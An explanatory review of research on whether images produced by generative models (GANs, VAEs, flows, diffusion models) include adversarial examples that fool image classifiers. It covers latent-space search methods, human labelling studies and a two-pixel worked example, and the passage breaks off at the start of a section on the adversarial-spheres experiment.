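# Do the images a generative model can produce include ones that fool classifiers?

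## What is a learned image manifold, and what would it mean for it to contain adversarial inputs?

A learned image manifold is the set of all images that a trained image generator can produce. The generator is a neural network that turns a latent code, usually a vector of random numbers, into an image. The images it can produce form a kind of surface inside the far larger space of all possible arrangements of pixels. An adversarial input is an image that makes an image classifier, another neural network, give a wrong answer even though people can plainly see what the image shows. Whether the manifold contains adversarial inputs depends on the generator, the classifier, and what "contain" means. In a weak sense, some generators' manifolds contain them automatically, but it takes evidence to establish that a manifold contains them in a stronger sense.

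### Classifiers and the images that fool them

To a computer, an image is a list of numbers. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, the format of the widely used CIFAR-10 collection of small photographs, has 3,072 numbers, so each picture is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space called pixel space. An image classifier is a function f that assigns each point in this space a label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Training adjusts f until its labels match human labels on a large set of examples. A good classifier then does well on new photographs of the same sort, but it also labels every other point in pixel space, including television static, and the training examples do little to constrain those labels directly.

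Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that such functions also misclassify images very close to ordinary photographs. They took an image x that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change r that would make f(x + r) return that label while keeping every pixel within its allowed range. The search succeeded for every network and every image they tried, and the changes were hard to see. In one set of pictures, AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled every altered image "ostrich". They named these altered images adversarial examples. A sizeable share of them also fooled other networks trained on different images.

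The usual formal definition limits how much the image can change. If x is a correctly classified image and δ is a perturbation, then x + δ is a norm-bounded adversarial example when f mislabels it and the size of δ, measured by a chosen norm, is at most ε. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) use the most common setting for CIFAR-10, in which no pixel value may change by more than 8/255 of its full range. They say the problem remains unsolved after more than a decade of work, and that neural networks are still far less robust than human vision.

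The ceiling ε also ensures that the true label stays the same. If the change is too small for a person to notice, a picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat, and nobody has to check. Anyone who drops the ceiling needs another way to determine the true label.

### The manifold hypothesis

Most points in pixel space look like static, and the manifold hypothesis is a claim about where the recognisable pictures are. In *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2024) state it as the claim that high-dimensional data of interest often lie on an unknown submanifold whose dimension is smaller than that of the surrounding space. A manifold is a set that looks flat from close up, like the surface of a globe. That surface sits in three-dimensional space but is two-dimensional, because two numbers fix a position on it. For images of some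 kind, the dimension of the manifold is roughly the number of independent ways in which an image can vary and still be of that kind.

Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues give several reasons to believe this. Drawing pixel values at random would practically never produce a natural image, so natural images take up almost none of the pixel space. A photograph can be deformed slightly and still be a natural image, which suggests that natural images form a smooth set rather than isolated points. Finally, without further assumptions, the number of examples needed to learn a distribution grows exponentially with its dimension, so generative models could hardly succeed with the data they have if that dimension were as large as the number of pixel values.

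Direct measurements also give a low dimension for natural images. Salvatore and colleagues estimated it at about 20 for each CIFAR-10 class with a nearest-neighbour method, and at about 10 with a method that counts the directions in which the images vary appreciably. The nearest-neighbour method underestimates when samples are few, so the true figure may well be higher, but both estimates are far below 3,072, the number of pixel values in each image.

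The manifold hypothesis is an idealisation. The dimension may differ from place to place, the set may have sharp corners, or the data may lie near a manifold rather than exactly on it. In that last case, researchers have to choose how close an adversarial image must be to count as "on the manifold".

### Four kinds of generator

A generative model learns from examples to produce new ones that seem to come from the same source. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes families of these models, four of which can serve as a map G from codes z to images G(z). The codes come from a simple distribution, most often the standard normal, where each code is a list of independent bell-curve numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

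A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. The generator turns codes into images, the discriminator learns to tell those images from real ones, and the generator learns to make images that the discriminator mistakes for real. (The "adversarial" in the name refers to this contest, not to adversarial examples.) The code usually has far fewer numbers than the image has pixels, so the possible outputs occupy only a tiny part of pixel space. According to *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2025), these outputs form a k-dimensional manifold if each of the k numbers in the code moves the image in a direction independent of the others. A GAN has no formula for how probable a given image is, and no built-in way to recover a code from an image.

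Unlike a standard GAN, a variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that maps an image to a narrow distribution of likely codes, as well as a decoder that maps a code to an image. Training rewards faithful reconstruction and penalises codes that stray from the simple distribution used for sampling. In the common version, the decoder specifies a Gaussian distribution around a mean image. This distribution has some density at every point of pixel space, so a VAE taken literally can produce any image. If one keeps only the mean image for each code, the outputs form a thin set, as with a GAN.

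In a normalising flow the map is invertible by construction. Every code gives one image and every image has exactly one code, which forces the code to have as many numbers as the image. In exchange the model has an exact formula for the density of any image x:

log p(x) = log p_Z(G⁻¹(x)) + log |det J(x)|

Here p_Z is the density of the codes and J is the matrix of derivatives of the inverse map G⁻¹, so the last term accounts for how much the map stretches or squeezes space near x. The term "learned manifold" applies only loosely to a flow, because its outputs fill the whole of pixel space and it learns only how to distribute probability over them. To imitate data that lie close to a lower-dimensional surface, a flow has to squeeze a full-dimensional distribution almost flat, which causes numerical problems. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues point to work in which trained flows that are invertible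 in theory failed to invert on a computer.

A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that adds noise to a real image in small steps until only noise remains. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. The standard sampler adds fresh randomness at each step, so its latent code is, strictly speaking, the starting noise plus all the later draws. A deterministic sampler instead follows an ordinary differential equation, called the probability-flow equation, and gives one image for each starting noise. *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) describes it as a reparameterisation of the same process, meaning that both samplers give the same distribution of images at every noise level. In this form, a diffusion model resembles a flow, with a code as large as the image. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues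 caution that the resemblance is incomplete, because the learned gradient can grow without bound as the noise vanishes, and a unique path in each direction is then no longer guaranteed.

### Data manifold, learned manifold, typical region

The data manifold is the set on which real images of some kind lie, if the manifold hypothesis is right. Nobody has a description of it for natural images. The learned manifold is the set of images a particular generator can produce. One can compute with it, and it changes with each newly trained generator. Ideally the two manifolds would coincide, but they can differ in several ways.

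Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues show that an autoencoder, a pair of encoder and decoder like those in a VAE, can reconstruct every real image perfectly even if the encoder leaves parts of the latent space empty. The decoder was never trained on codes from those parts, so the images it produces from them may lie off the data manifold. A second problem arises if the real images form disconnected regions. A continuous map from a connected latent space cannot reproduce these regions exactly, because its range is connected and must include images between them. Between the 4s and the 9s, for example, it would produce figures that are not clearly either.

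The training data can differ as well. Peng and colleagues study attackers who train a generator on public faces to reconstruct the private photographs used to train a face classifier. The generator approximates the manifold of the public images, and the attack works to the extent that the private images lie close to that manifold.

The typical region is the part of the latent space where nearly all random draws fall, together with the images those draws produce. In high dimensions, it can exclude the point where the density is highest. For a code of 100 standard normal numbers, the density is highest at the origin, but more than 99% of draws lie at a distance of between 8 and 12 from it. The generator will also produce an image from a code at distance 30, but training included no such codes, so nothing pushed that image towards realism.

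This matters for latent search, which looks for misclassified images by changing the code instead of the pixels. The search follows the classifier's errors and can leave the typical region unless it is constrained. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) searched learned generators whose codes had ten numbers. To constrain the search, they kept each number between −2 and 2, matching the truncated normal distribution they assumed for the codes.

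### Who decides that the classifier is wrong?

Latent search usually drops the limit on pixel changes, so the true label can no longer be assumed to match that of a starting image. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) defines adversarial examples for this situation. The paper considers an attacker who makes a new stop sign, perhaps smaller or in another typeface, instead of putting stickers on an existing one. Drivers recognise the new sign, but a classifier does not. Let o be an oracle, a function that gives the true label of every image in its domain O, the set of legitimate images. An unrestricted adversarial example for a classifier f is any image x in O for which o(x) ≠ f(x). Norm-bounded examples are the special case in which x also lies within ε of a correctly classified test image.

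The definition is very wide. It covers an unaltered holiday photograph of a dog that the classifier labels a wolf, since the image need not be designed to fool the classifier or made from a starting image. Song and colleagues observe that the range of an ideal generator would be exactly O, so one could in principle list every unrestricted adversarial example by going through the codes. Asking whether that range includes such images is then the same as asking whether the classifier ever errs on a legitimate image, and any real classifier surely does. In practice, the difficulty comes from the generator's faults.

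Stutz and colleagues gave a narrower definition. Let x be an image with label y, f the classifier, and p the true distribution of the data. An on-manifold adversarial example is a changed version x̃ of x such that f(x̃) ≠ y while p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other label y′. The classifier no longer outputs y, although y is still the most likely label for x̃ under the process that produces real images. The condition on p rules out changes that actually turn a 5 into a 6. It also ties x̃ to the data manifold, because these conditional probabilities are meaningful only where real data can occur.

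Neither definition provides a way to find the true label. Song and colleagues' oracle stands for human judgement, and they paid people to label the generated images. Stutz and colleagues' definition uses probabilities from a distribution that nobody knows for natural images, so they trained a separate generator for each class and assumed, for example, that the generator for 5s makes only 5s. They concede that the generated images do not always belong to the true manifold, and a letter "A" in one of their figures is visibly misshapen.

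No program can supply the true label of every legitimate natural image. Such a program would be a perfect classifier, and there would be no reason to use a fallible one. Checking the classifier against a second fallible one would show only where the two disagree, not where the first is wrong. The exception is an artificial set of images, such as letters that a program draws from known fonts, where the instructions for making each image include its label.

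### Three meanings of "contain"

The claim that a learned manifold contains adversarial inputs can mean any of the following, where G is a generator, f is a classifier and o is a source of true labels.

- Existence: some code z gives a legitimate image that the classifier gets wrong, f(G(z)) ≠ o(G(z)).
- Appreciable probability: a random code gives such an image with a probability above some stated level, say one in a thousand.
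- Membership of the data manifold: some code gives such an image, and the image also lies on the data manifold.

An invertible flow "contains" every misclassified image x, such as one of the "ostriches" of Szegedy and colleagues, because the code z = G⁻¹(x) gives G(z) = x. This is true even of an untrained flow, or of the map that returns its code unchanged as an image, so finding a code for an adversarial image is no evidence about the flow. The images a GAN can produce, and the mean images of a VAE, form only a thin subset of image space, so whether they include an adversarial image needs to be shown. A single code is enough to show this, even a strange one far outside the typical region.

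The normal distribution gives every open region of codes a nonzero probability. So if an image stays misclassified under small changes to its code, its existence implies that random sampling will eventually produce similar misclassified images. This could take longer than the age of the universe, though, and a search that reports only its successes doesn't show how probable such images are.

The relevant meaning depends on who is asking. An attacker who can pick the code needs only one adversarial image to exist, as long as people accept the picture. Someone who trains a classifier on generated images should care how probable adversarial images are, since nobody picks the codes by hand. Someone who wants to know how well the classifier will do on real photographs needs the third meaning.

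### A worked example on a line

To illustrate these ideas in two dimensions, suppose a picture has only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, whose values may be negative. Real pictures always have x₂ = 0, so the data manifold is a straight line, along which x₁ follows the standard normal distribution. The true label is the sign of x₁. Suppose people still judge by x₁ alone when a picture lies somewhat off the line.

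The first example is the classifier sign(x₁ + 10·x₂). It is perfect on the line, where x₂ = 0 and the second term vanishes. The real picture (0.5, 0) has a score of 0.5. Changing x₂ to −0.06 lowers the score to 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 and flips the answer. Because x₂ never varied in training, any other weight on it would have fitted the data as well as 10 did.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, proposed this as a general explanation. In their account, the boundary between two classes can separate the data correctly and still be slanted so that it lies close to them, since tilting it along a direction in which the data hardly vary does not reduce accuracy. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves a related result for small neural networks. Under certain assumptions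 about the network, when the data lie on a flat subspace, moving any data point along one fixed direction perpendicular to the subspace can flip its label.

A perfect generator for these data is G(z) = (z, 0). Its range is the line, and the classifier labels every point on the line correctly, so the learned manifold contains no adversarial inputs in any of the three senses. Points a short distance off the line can still fool the classifier.

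If the generator is instead the flow G(z₁, z₂) = (z₁, 0.001·z₂), it squeezes a two-dimensional cloud almost onto the line. The code (0.5, −60) produces the adversarial picture (0.5, −0.06), but its second coordinate is 60 standard deviations from the mean, and the chance of drawing one that low is less than one in 10⁷⁸⁰. The classifier still errs on about 0.3% of the flow's random samples, nearly all of them pictures with x₁ within 0.03 of zero, where a tiny error in x₂ is enough to change the predicted class.

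The second classifier, sign(x₁ − 0.2), ignores x₂ and puts the boundary at x₁ = 0.2 instead of 0. It misclassifies real images with x₁ between 0 and 0.2, which are 7.9% of the data. The perfect generator produces these images at the same rate, so its range contains misclassified images in all three senses. These are ordinary mistakes, and more training data near zero would help correct them.

The third case pairs the first classifier with a faulty generator, G(z) = (z, −0.06·z²), whose range bends away from the line. The score of a generated picture is z − 0.6·z², which is negative for every z above 1.67. At z = 2, for example, the picture is (2, −0.24) and the score is −0.4, although x₁ is positive. Codes above 1.67 make up 4.8% of random draws. People would label these pictures without hesitation, but the classifier gets them wrong, even though it makes no mistakes on real data.

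Images on the data manifold can also be very improbable. A classifier that is right everywhere on the line except between 4.0 and 4.1 misclassifies real pictures, but a perfect generator would produce one of them only about once in 90,000 samples.

| Classifier | Generator | Does some code give an error? | Share of random samples misclassified | Are there errors on the data line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
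| sign(x₁ + 10·x₂) | perfect, (z, 0) | no | 0% | no |
| sign(x₁ + 10·x₂) | flow, (z₁, 0.001·z₂) | yes | 0.3% | no |
| sign(x₁ + 10·x₂) | faulty, (z, −0.06·z²) | yes | 4.8% | no |
| sign(x₁ − 0.2) | perfect, (z, 0) | yes | 7.9% | yes |
| wrong only from 4.0 to 4.1 | perfect, (z, 0) | yes | 0.001% | yes |

An experimenter who saw only generated pictures, human labels and the classifier's answers would record an error rate of 4.8% in the third row and 7.9% in the fourth. The experimenter could not tell from those rates that only one of the two classifiers is flawless on real data. In two dimensions we can look at the line to find out, but nobody can draw it for photographs, so an experimenter has to argue by other means that the generated images lie on it.

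## What did searches of GAN and VAE latent spaces find?

Searches of latent spaces nearly always find codes whose images fool the target classifier, and they have done so for many pairs of generator and classifier. Where researchers asked people to label the images, the labels mostly matched what the generator was supposed to show. For those pairs, this establishes existence, the first of the three meanings of "contain". The experiments give much less information about how probable such images are, and very little about whether they lie on the data manifold.

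### Searching around a real image

A latent search passes the generator's image directly to the target classifier and adjusts the code until the label changes. In *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) used this method to look for misclassified images close to a given real one. They worked mainly with MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, and trained a GAN whose codes had 64 numbers. They preferred GANs to VAEs because VAEs tend to produce blurrier images.

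They trained a separate network, the inverter I, to map a real image to its code. Training penalised differences between a real image x and its reconstruction G(I(x)), and between a random code z and the code I(G(z)) recovered from its image. The search for a given x then went as follows.

1. Compute the code I(x).
2. Draw 5,000 random codes within a small distance of I(x), turn each into an image, and ask the classifier for its label.
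3. If no label differs from f(x), increase the distance by 0.01 and draw again.
4. Otherwise, keep the code nearest to I(x) among those that changed the label.

This search needs only the classifier's answers, so it also works on classifiers without gradients, such as a random forest, which takes a vote among decision trees. On 100 test digits, the nearest code that changed the label was at an average distance of 1.24 for a random forest with 90.45% accuracy, and 1.61 for LeNet, an early neural network for digits, with 98.71% accuracy. A typical code in this space has length 8, so these distances are about 16% and 20% of that. Across 80 classifiers, Zhao and colleagues found that the more accurate ones generally required larger moves to change their label.

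The search widens its range until the classifier's label differs from f(x), its label for the original image, but the new label may be correct for the new image. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they assume small moves in latent space keep the class, and that images from larger moves can look like another class. In their second experiment, which used photographs of churches and towers, the search changed "church" to "tower" by sharpening roofs, narrowing buildings, and in some cases turning a tree into a tower. Where the new image contains a new tower, the label "tower" is arguably correct.

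In a small pilot study with 20 digits and 13 responses to each question, people said that 88% of the images found for the random forest looked handwritten, and 71% of those for LeNet. They also judged which of two altered digits was closer to the original. These answers show that the images were plausible, but a plausible image can be of a different digit from the one the search began with.

### Searching from scratch

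Song and colleagues dealt with this by having people label every image they counted. They also dropped the real starting image. Their generator g(z, y) takes a label y as well as a code z, so g(z, 7) should be a 7 for any z. It is an auxiliary classifier GAN, meaning that a second classifier c, trained alongside the generator, learns to predict the labels of real and generated images. The search starts at a random code z⁰ and changes z to reduce a loss with three parts:

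L = L₀ + λ₁·L₁ + λ₂·L₂

L₀ = −log f(target | g(z, source))

L₁ = the average over all coordinates i of max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0)

L₂ = −log c(source | g(z, source))

"Source" is the class the image should show, "target" is the wrong answer sought from the attacked classifier, and f(target | x) is that classifier's confidence in the wrong answer for image x. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third parts count.

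The first part, L₀, falls as the classifier becomes more confident in the wrong answer. On its own, it might lead every search to the same image, or to a code that the generator never met in training. L₁ discourages this by adding to the loss when any coordinate of the code moves more than ε from its value in z⁰. Song and colleagues introduced L₁ to keep the results diverse, but because z⁰ is drawn at random, L₁ also keeps the search near the typical region. The search can still move a coordinate further than ε if that lowers L₀ enough.

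L₂ is meant to keep the search from turning a 5 into a real 6. It rises when the auxiliary classifier no longer assigns the image to the source class. This helps only if the auxiliary classifier and the target classifier make different mistakes, which Song and colleagues hypothesize. They used L₂ for house numbers and faces, but set its weight to zero in all their MNIST runs. For the digits, the only part of the loss that protected the true label was the term keeping the search close to z⁰, so the claim that the images still show the source digit depends on the human labels.

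Both networks are differentiable, so the search can compute how the loss responds to each number in the code and adjust all of them at once to lower it. After a fixed number of steps, between 100 and 500 depending on the experiment, the program checks the classifier's answer. If the answer is not one the search was meant to produce, the program draws a new z⁰ and starts again.

### What the success rates count

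Song and colleagues tested classifiers built to resist norm-bounded attacks on MNIST, SVHN (house numbers from Google Street View) and CelebA (celebrity faces, classified as female or male). Five paid online workers labelled each generated image, choosing "N/A" if it showed nothing legitimate, and the majority vote set the label. On ordinary MNIST digits, the majority vote was right 99.6% of the time. All five workers agreed on only about half of the generated images.

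Two of the MNIST classifiers were certified defences, meaning that a mathematical proof limits how often small changes to an image can fool them. If no pixel changes by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can fool the first (Raghunathan and colleagues) on at most 35.0% of digits and the second (Kolter and Wong) on at most 5.8%. Song and colleagues generated 1,000 images of each digit to attack each network, and reported success rates of 86.6% against the first and 88.8% against the second.

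All 10,000 images made against each network fooled it, because the program discarded the attempts that did not. The success rate is the share of these images that people assigned to the intended class, so it doesn't measure how common the codes that fool the classifier are. The rate also varied between digits. People accepted more than 96% of the intended 8s, but only 48.3% and 57.3% of the intended 1s.

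A certificate covers only the small box of images around a given real digit. A digit generated from scratch will normally lie outside all these boxes, where the proof does not apply, so the results do not refute the certificates, as Song and colleagues point out. The experiment does show that a network with such a certificate is not necessarily reliable on digits in general.

The other classifiers had gone through adversarial training, which teaches a network to correctly label norm-bounded adversarial examples. For these classifiers, the search targeted a specific wrong class, with 100 images for each pair of classes. People assigned 85.2% of the images to the intended class for MNIST, 84.2% for SVHN and 91.1% for CelebA. A standard norm-bounded attack fooled the same networks on 10.4%, 59.9% and 20.5% of images, respectively. The two sets of figures measure different things, so we can't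 subtract one from the other, but they show that networks trained to resist small pixel changes still made the errors that latent search finds.

With these human labels, Song and colleagues have good evidence for existence, but none for appreciable probability.

### Whose errors are they?

Song and colleagues tested whether the images were simply bad digits, which other classifiers should also fail on. They took the images that had fooled Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network and that people had accepted, and gave them to five other networks. They repeated this with a variant of the search that also adds pixel noise of up to 0.3 to the generated image.

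| Network | Accuracy on ordinary test digits | Accuracy on found images | Accuracy on found images with pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madry, adversarially trained (the one attacked) | 98.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Madry design, ordinary training | 99.5% | 95.1% | 78.3% |
| ResNet, ordinary training | 99.3% | 92.7% | 73.8% |
| ResNet, adversarially trained | 99.4% | 93.7% | 84.9% |
| Raghunathan, certified | 95.8% | 77.1% | 78.1% |
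| Kolter and Wong, certified | 98.2% | 84.3% | 63.0% |

The third column has the results relevant to the learned manifold, because adding pixel noise to a generated image generally takes it off the manifold. Without noise, the other five networks still label between 77.1% and 95.1% of the images correctly, and the highest score comes from a network of the same design as the attacked one, trained in the ordinary way. Most of the errors are therefore specific to the attacked network, which supports the workers' judgement that the images show recognisable digits. It also means that which parts of a generator's range are adversarial depends mostly on the classifier.

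However, the five other networks misclassify these images five to eleven times as often as real test digits. Some of these errors may occur because the images are hard to classify, as a sloppy but genuine digit would be, and others may come from generator faults that affect several networks at once. The transfer figures aren't enough to separate the two causes.

### Do the images look real?

Song and colleagues also showed people a real picture beside an adversarial one and asked which was artificial. Guessing would give 50%. Against the Raghunathan network, people were right in 76.8% of pairs for images found by latent search, and in 92.9% for norm-bounded attacks with perturbations large enough to fool the network about as often. Against the Kolter and Wong network, the figures were 78.2% for latent search and 87.6% for norm-bounded attacks. Latent search therefore produced more natural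 pictures than these norm-bounded attacks did, but people could still usually tell them from real ones. This counts against assuming that the images lie on the data manifold.

The comparison doesn't show whether the search made the images look artificial or the generator's ordinary samples would have looked just as artificial. Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019) included ordinary samples as a control in *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, using StyleGAN, a GAN that makes large, detailed pictures. StyleGAN converts the code into "style" variables, which set features such as viewpoint, furniture and colour at each layer of the generator, and adds random "noise" variables, which set fine details. The search changed the style or the noise in small steps, following the gradient of the classifier's loss, and stopped once the classifier gave a wrong answer.

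Workers saw real pictures, ordinary StyleGAN samples and adversarial images, and judged whether each was real. They called 74.7% of the ordinary samples real, compared with 74.3% of the adversarial images made by altering noise and 70.8% of those made by altering style. The search therefore reduced realism only slightly. The clearest human labels in this group of experiments came from a separate test with 4,800 images of scenes, cars and cats. The majority of three workers chose the intended class for 99.7% of the noise-based images and 98.7% of the style-based ones.

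The search also needed few updates. On scene photographs, it took 3.7 on average when it changed the noise and 6.8 when it changed the style. These low counts are more informative than the mere existence of images that fool the classifier, since the scene classifier was right on only 87.7% of real test photographs and was likely to misclassify some generated ones anyway.

Poursaeed and colleagues then gave 800 of their images to a different network, one certified by random smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. The search had never used this network, but the network's accuracy fell from 63.1% on clean images to 37.8% on the noise-based images and 21.7% on the style-based ones. Errors carried over much more readily here than among Song and colleagues' digit classifiers. However, the smoothed network was already weak on clean images, and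 certificates of this kind again cover only small pixel changes.

Adding 100,000 adversarial images to a training set of 400,000 ordinary ones raised the scene classifier's accuracy on new adversarial images from 0% to 81.2% for noise and 76.9% for style. Accuracy on clean images fell only from 87.7% to 87.6%. Poursaeed and colleagues explain this by saying the adversarial images lie on "the manifold of realistic images". The result fits that explanation but doesn't establish it, since a large network could also learn to classify a separate group of slightly unrealistic images without losing accuracy on real ones.

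Changing the style variables directly, layer by layer, can produce combinations that no starting code would give, so the search can reach a larger set of images than StyleGAN produces from its codes. This matters less for the noise variables, which are random inputs in normal use as well, though the search may still push them to improbable values.

### Random changes and worst-case changes

Learning how probable fooling images are requires comparing the search with random sampling. In *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues made this comparison for edited photographs of faces. They used Fader Networks, which encode a photograph and decode it with adjustable attributes such as eyeglasses, age or nose shape. The search changed only the attribute values. The target was a gender classifier with 99.7% accuracy.

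When the search could adjust only one attribute, it lowered the classifier's accuracy on 500 test faces to 52.0% for eyeglasses, 35.0% for age and 14.0% for nose shape. When it could adjust three attributes at once, accuracy fell to between 1% and 3%. Random settings were much less effective. With the same Fader Networks, accuracy stayed between 81% and 96% even when a face counted as an error if any of ten random settings fooled the classifier.

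But with AttGAN, another face editor, and five attributes, random sampling beat the search, leaving accuracy at 32.8%, compared with 70.4% for the search. A search that gets stuck in a poor region can miss errors that random sampling finds easily, so a failed search is weak evidence that a manifold contains no adversarial images. The accuracy figures also assume that the original photograph's label is still correct after editing. That is reasonable for eyeglasses, but less so for AttGAN, whose adjustable attributes included a moustache.

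Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020), in *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, made the comparison more systematic. For faces they used PIONEER, a generative autoencoder similar to a VAE, with codes of 511 numbers. They needed a way to add random noise to a code without leaving the distribution of codes, and used

l′ = (l + ε·δ) / √(1 + ε²)

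where l is the original code and δ is a fresh random draw. If l and δ are both standard normal, so is l′. Without the division, noise would lengthen the codes and take them out of the typical region.

The worst-case test shrank the code by the same factor and then searched for the most damaging change within a length limit. For faces, the limit was one tenth of the length of a typical code. The five gender classifiers tested were right on 94.9% to 98.2% of randomly generated faces, but on only 4.0% to 16.0% when the search could change the code. Adding random noise was a very inefficient way to find errors.

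These two results are compatible, because a region can hold few of the random codes and still lie close to most of them. Suppose a classifier errs whenever the first of the 511 numbers in the code is above 2, which happens in 2.3% of random draws. A search that can move the code by one tenth of its typical length, or about 2.26, can push the first number above 2 from anywhere above −0.26, which covers 60% of draws. Buzhinsky and colleagues have strong evidence that nearly every image has an adversarial neighbour. This does not imply that a random image is likely to be adversarial, and their figures give an error rate of roughly 2% to 5% on random faces, close to the classifiers' error rate on real ones.

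Both figures depend on the generator making the class it was asked for, because the images were labelled with the generator's class and no human checked them. When Buzhinsky and colleagues shrank the code by 11%, they found visible artefacts in about half of the smallest successful changes to faces. Those codes were more probable under the assumed normal distribution than the ones the search had started from, so high density does not guarantee realism. PIONEER had trained only on codes of a single fixed length. With 29% shrinkage the pictures looked better, but the classifiers did even worse, at 4.0% to 9.3%, so artefacts are unlikely to explain all of the errors.

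They were more sceptical of their MNIST results, because the search there needed much larger changes, which took it into parts of the latent space where the generators had not been trained. If the digit is legible, an image found this way still shows that the generator can produce images that fool classifiers, but it is a poor guide to what random sampling would produce.

They also confirmed part of what Zhao and colleagues had reported. On faces and scenes, classifiers that were more accurate on real images needed larger latent changes before they made mistakes. Resistance to pixel perturbations did not increase the latent change needed. Training one face classifier on noisy images made the smallest pixel change that fooled it about three and a half times as large, but the smallest latent change that fooled it stayed about the same.

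### Searching with the label alone

The gradient searches require a copy of the target classifier. *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (Na, Ji and Kim, 2022) describes Latent-HSJA, a method that requires only that the attacker can submit images and see the top label. It starts from a source photograph, which the final image should resemble, and a second photograph that the classifier already assigns to the wrong class the attacker wants. An encoder finds StyleGAN2 codes for both. The search then moves the second code towards the first, querying the classifier along the way to make sure the image keeps the wrong label.

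Every result fools the classifier, from the first query to the last, and more queries make it look more like the source. Na and colleagues measured this for a classifier that identifies 307 people by their faces, using LPIPS, an automatic score of how different two pictures look. The score fell from 0.164 after 500 queries to 0.049 after 20,000. The same procedure applied directly to pixels started much worse, at 0.313, but ended better, at 0.029. They also fooled a commercial celebrity-recognition service, with its owner's permission, on five pairs of photographs.

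These scores are a poor substitute for labels. An image partway between two faces may look like the source, the other person, or nobody in particular, and the wrong answer is clearly a mistake only if the image looks like the source. Na and colleagues note that some results were unsatisfactory even when the two codes were very close. Their search also gives each of the generator's 18 layers its own vector of 512 numbers, so it can reach images outside the set that ordinary codes produce, as a direct search over styles can.

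The early lead and later stall of the latent method suggest that the learned manifold itself gets in the way. Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, blame its low dimension, which leaves the search few directions to move in, and the errors that come from encoding and decoding a photograph. Their solution is to take only the difference between two decoded images and add it to the original photograph x:

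x′ = x + G(z) − G(E(x))

E is the encoder of an ordinary autoencoder, and the search changes z. If z equals E(x), the two decoded images cancel and x′ is the original photograph. On a face-identity task, this method reached an LPIPS of 0.0029 after 10,000 queries, compared with the 0.053 that Na and colleagues had reported for their method.

The improvement comes from no longer requiring the image to be in the range of G, which is the condition that matters here. The image x′ is a real photograph plus a small pattern, so it may lie outside that range. When Khine and colleagues removed this step and used G(z) directly, the images were blurred and had distorted colours. Their main results show how to use directions from the autoencoder to find adversarial examples near a photograph. These results are not evidence about the autoencoder's own manifold under any of the three meanings.

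### Changing the generator instead of the code

Other methods leave the learned manifold by altering the generator. AT-GAN starts with a normally trained GAN and continues to train its generator until images from random codes fool a target classifier. Adversarial Pivotal Tuning finds the code of a given photograph, keeps that code fixed, and adjusts the generator's weights until the resulting image fools the classifier while still resembling the photograph.

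An attacker may not care whether the generator's weights are fixed or retrained, since both approaches yield pictures that fool the classifier. But only a search with fixed weights tests what the original manifold contains, because it looks for errors in a set of images that existed before anyone chose a target. Retraining creates a new set shaped by the classifier's weaknesses, so a high error rate among its random samples results from the training. In the two-pixel example, retraining could bend the perfect generator's line (z, 0) into the curve (z, −0.06·z²), and the 4.8% error rate on the curve would not be evidence about errors on the line.

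## Do adversarial inputs remain when the manifold is known exactly?

Adversarial inputs usually remain even when researchers know the manifold exactly, but searches find far fewer of them on the manifold than just beside it, and some classifiers have none. The evidence comes from artificial data, where a program makes every example from a known recipe. The generator is therefore exact, so anything a latent search finds lies on the data manifold. The recipe also supplies the true label, so any wrong answer is the classifier's mistake. However, the data are simple, consisting of letters, curves, plain rendered objects, or points that are not images at all.

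### Two accounts of where the errors lie

According to the off-manifold account, training fits a classifier's outputs on the data manifold but leaves them arbitrary elsewhere. A small change to an image's pixels nearly always moves it off the manifold. The two-pixel classifier sign(x₁ + 10·x₂) misclassifies images for this reason.

According to the on-manifold account, the classifier also gets some images wrong that the real process could produce. These are ordinary mistakes, like those of sign(x₁ − 0.2), but they may be so rare that none appear in a random test set.

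Both accounts can be true of the same classifier. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows when each kind of error is possible. A classifier that is right wherever data occur has no adversarial examples if the data fill the whole space, but it can still have them if the data leave part of the space empty. A classifier that errs somewhere among the data can also have adversarial examples among the data. So if the off-manifold account explained every adversarial example, a latent search with an exact generator would find none.

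### Two concentric spheres

The simplest test uses random points instead of images. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), usually cited as *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues drew points in 500 dimensions at a distance of exactly 1 or 1.3 from the origin, and trained a network to tell which distance each point was at. The data manifold is a pair of concentric spheres, and a point's distance from the origin gives its true label.

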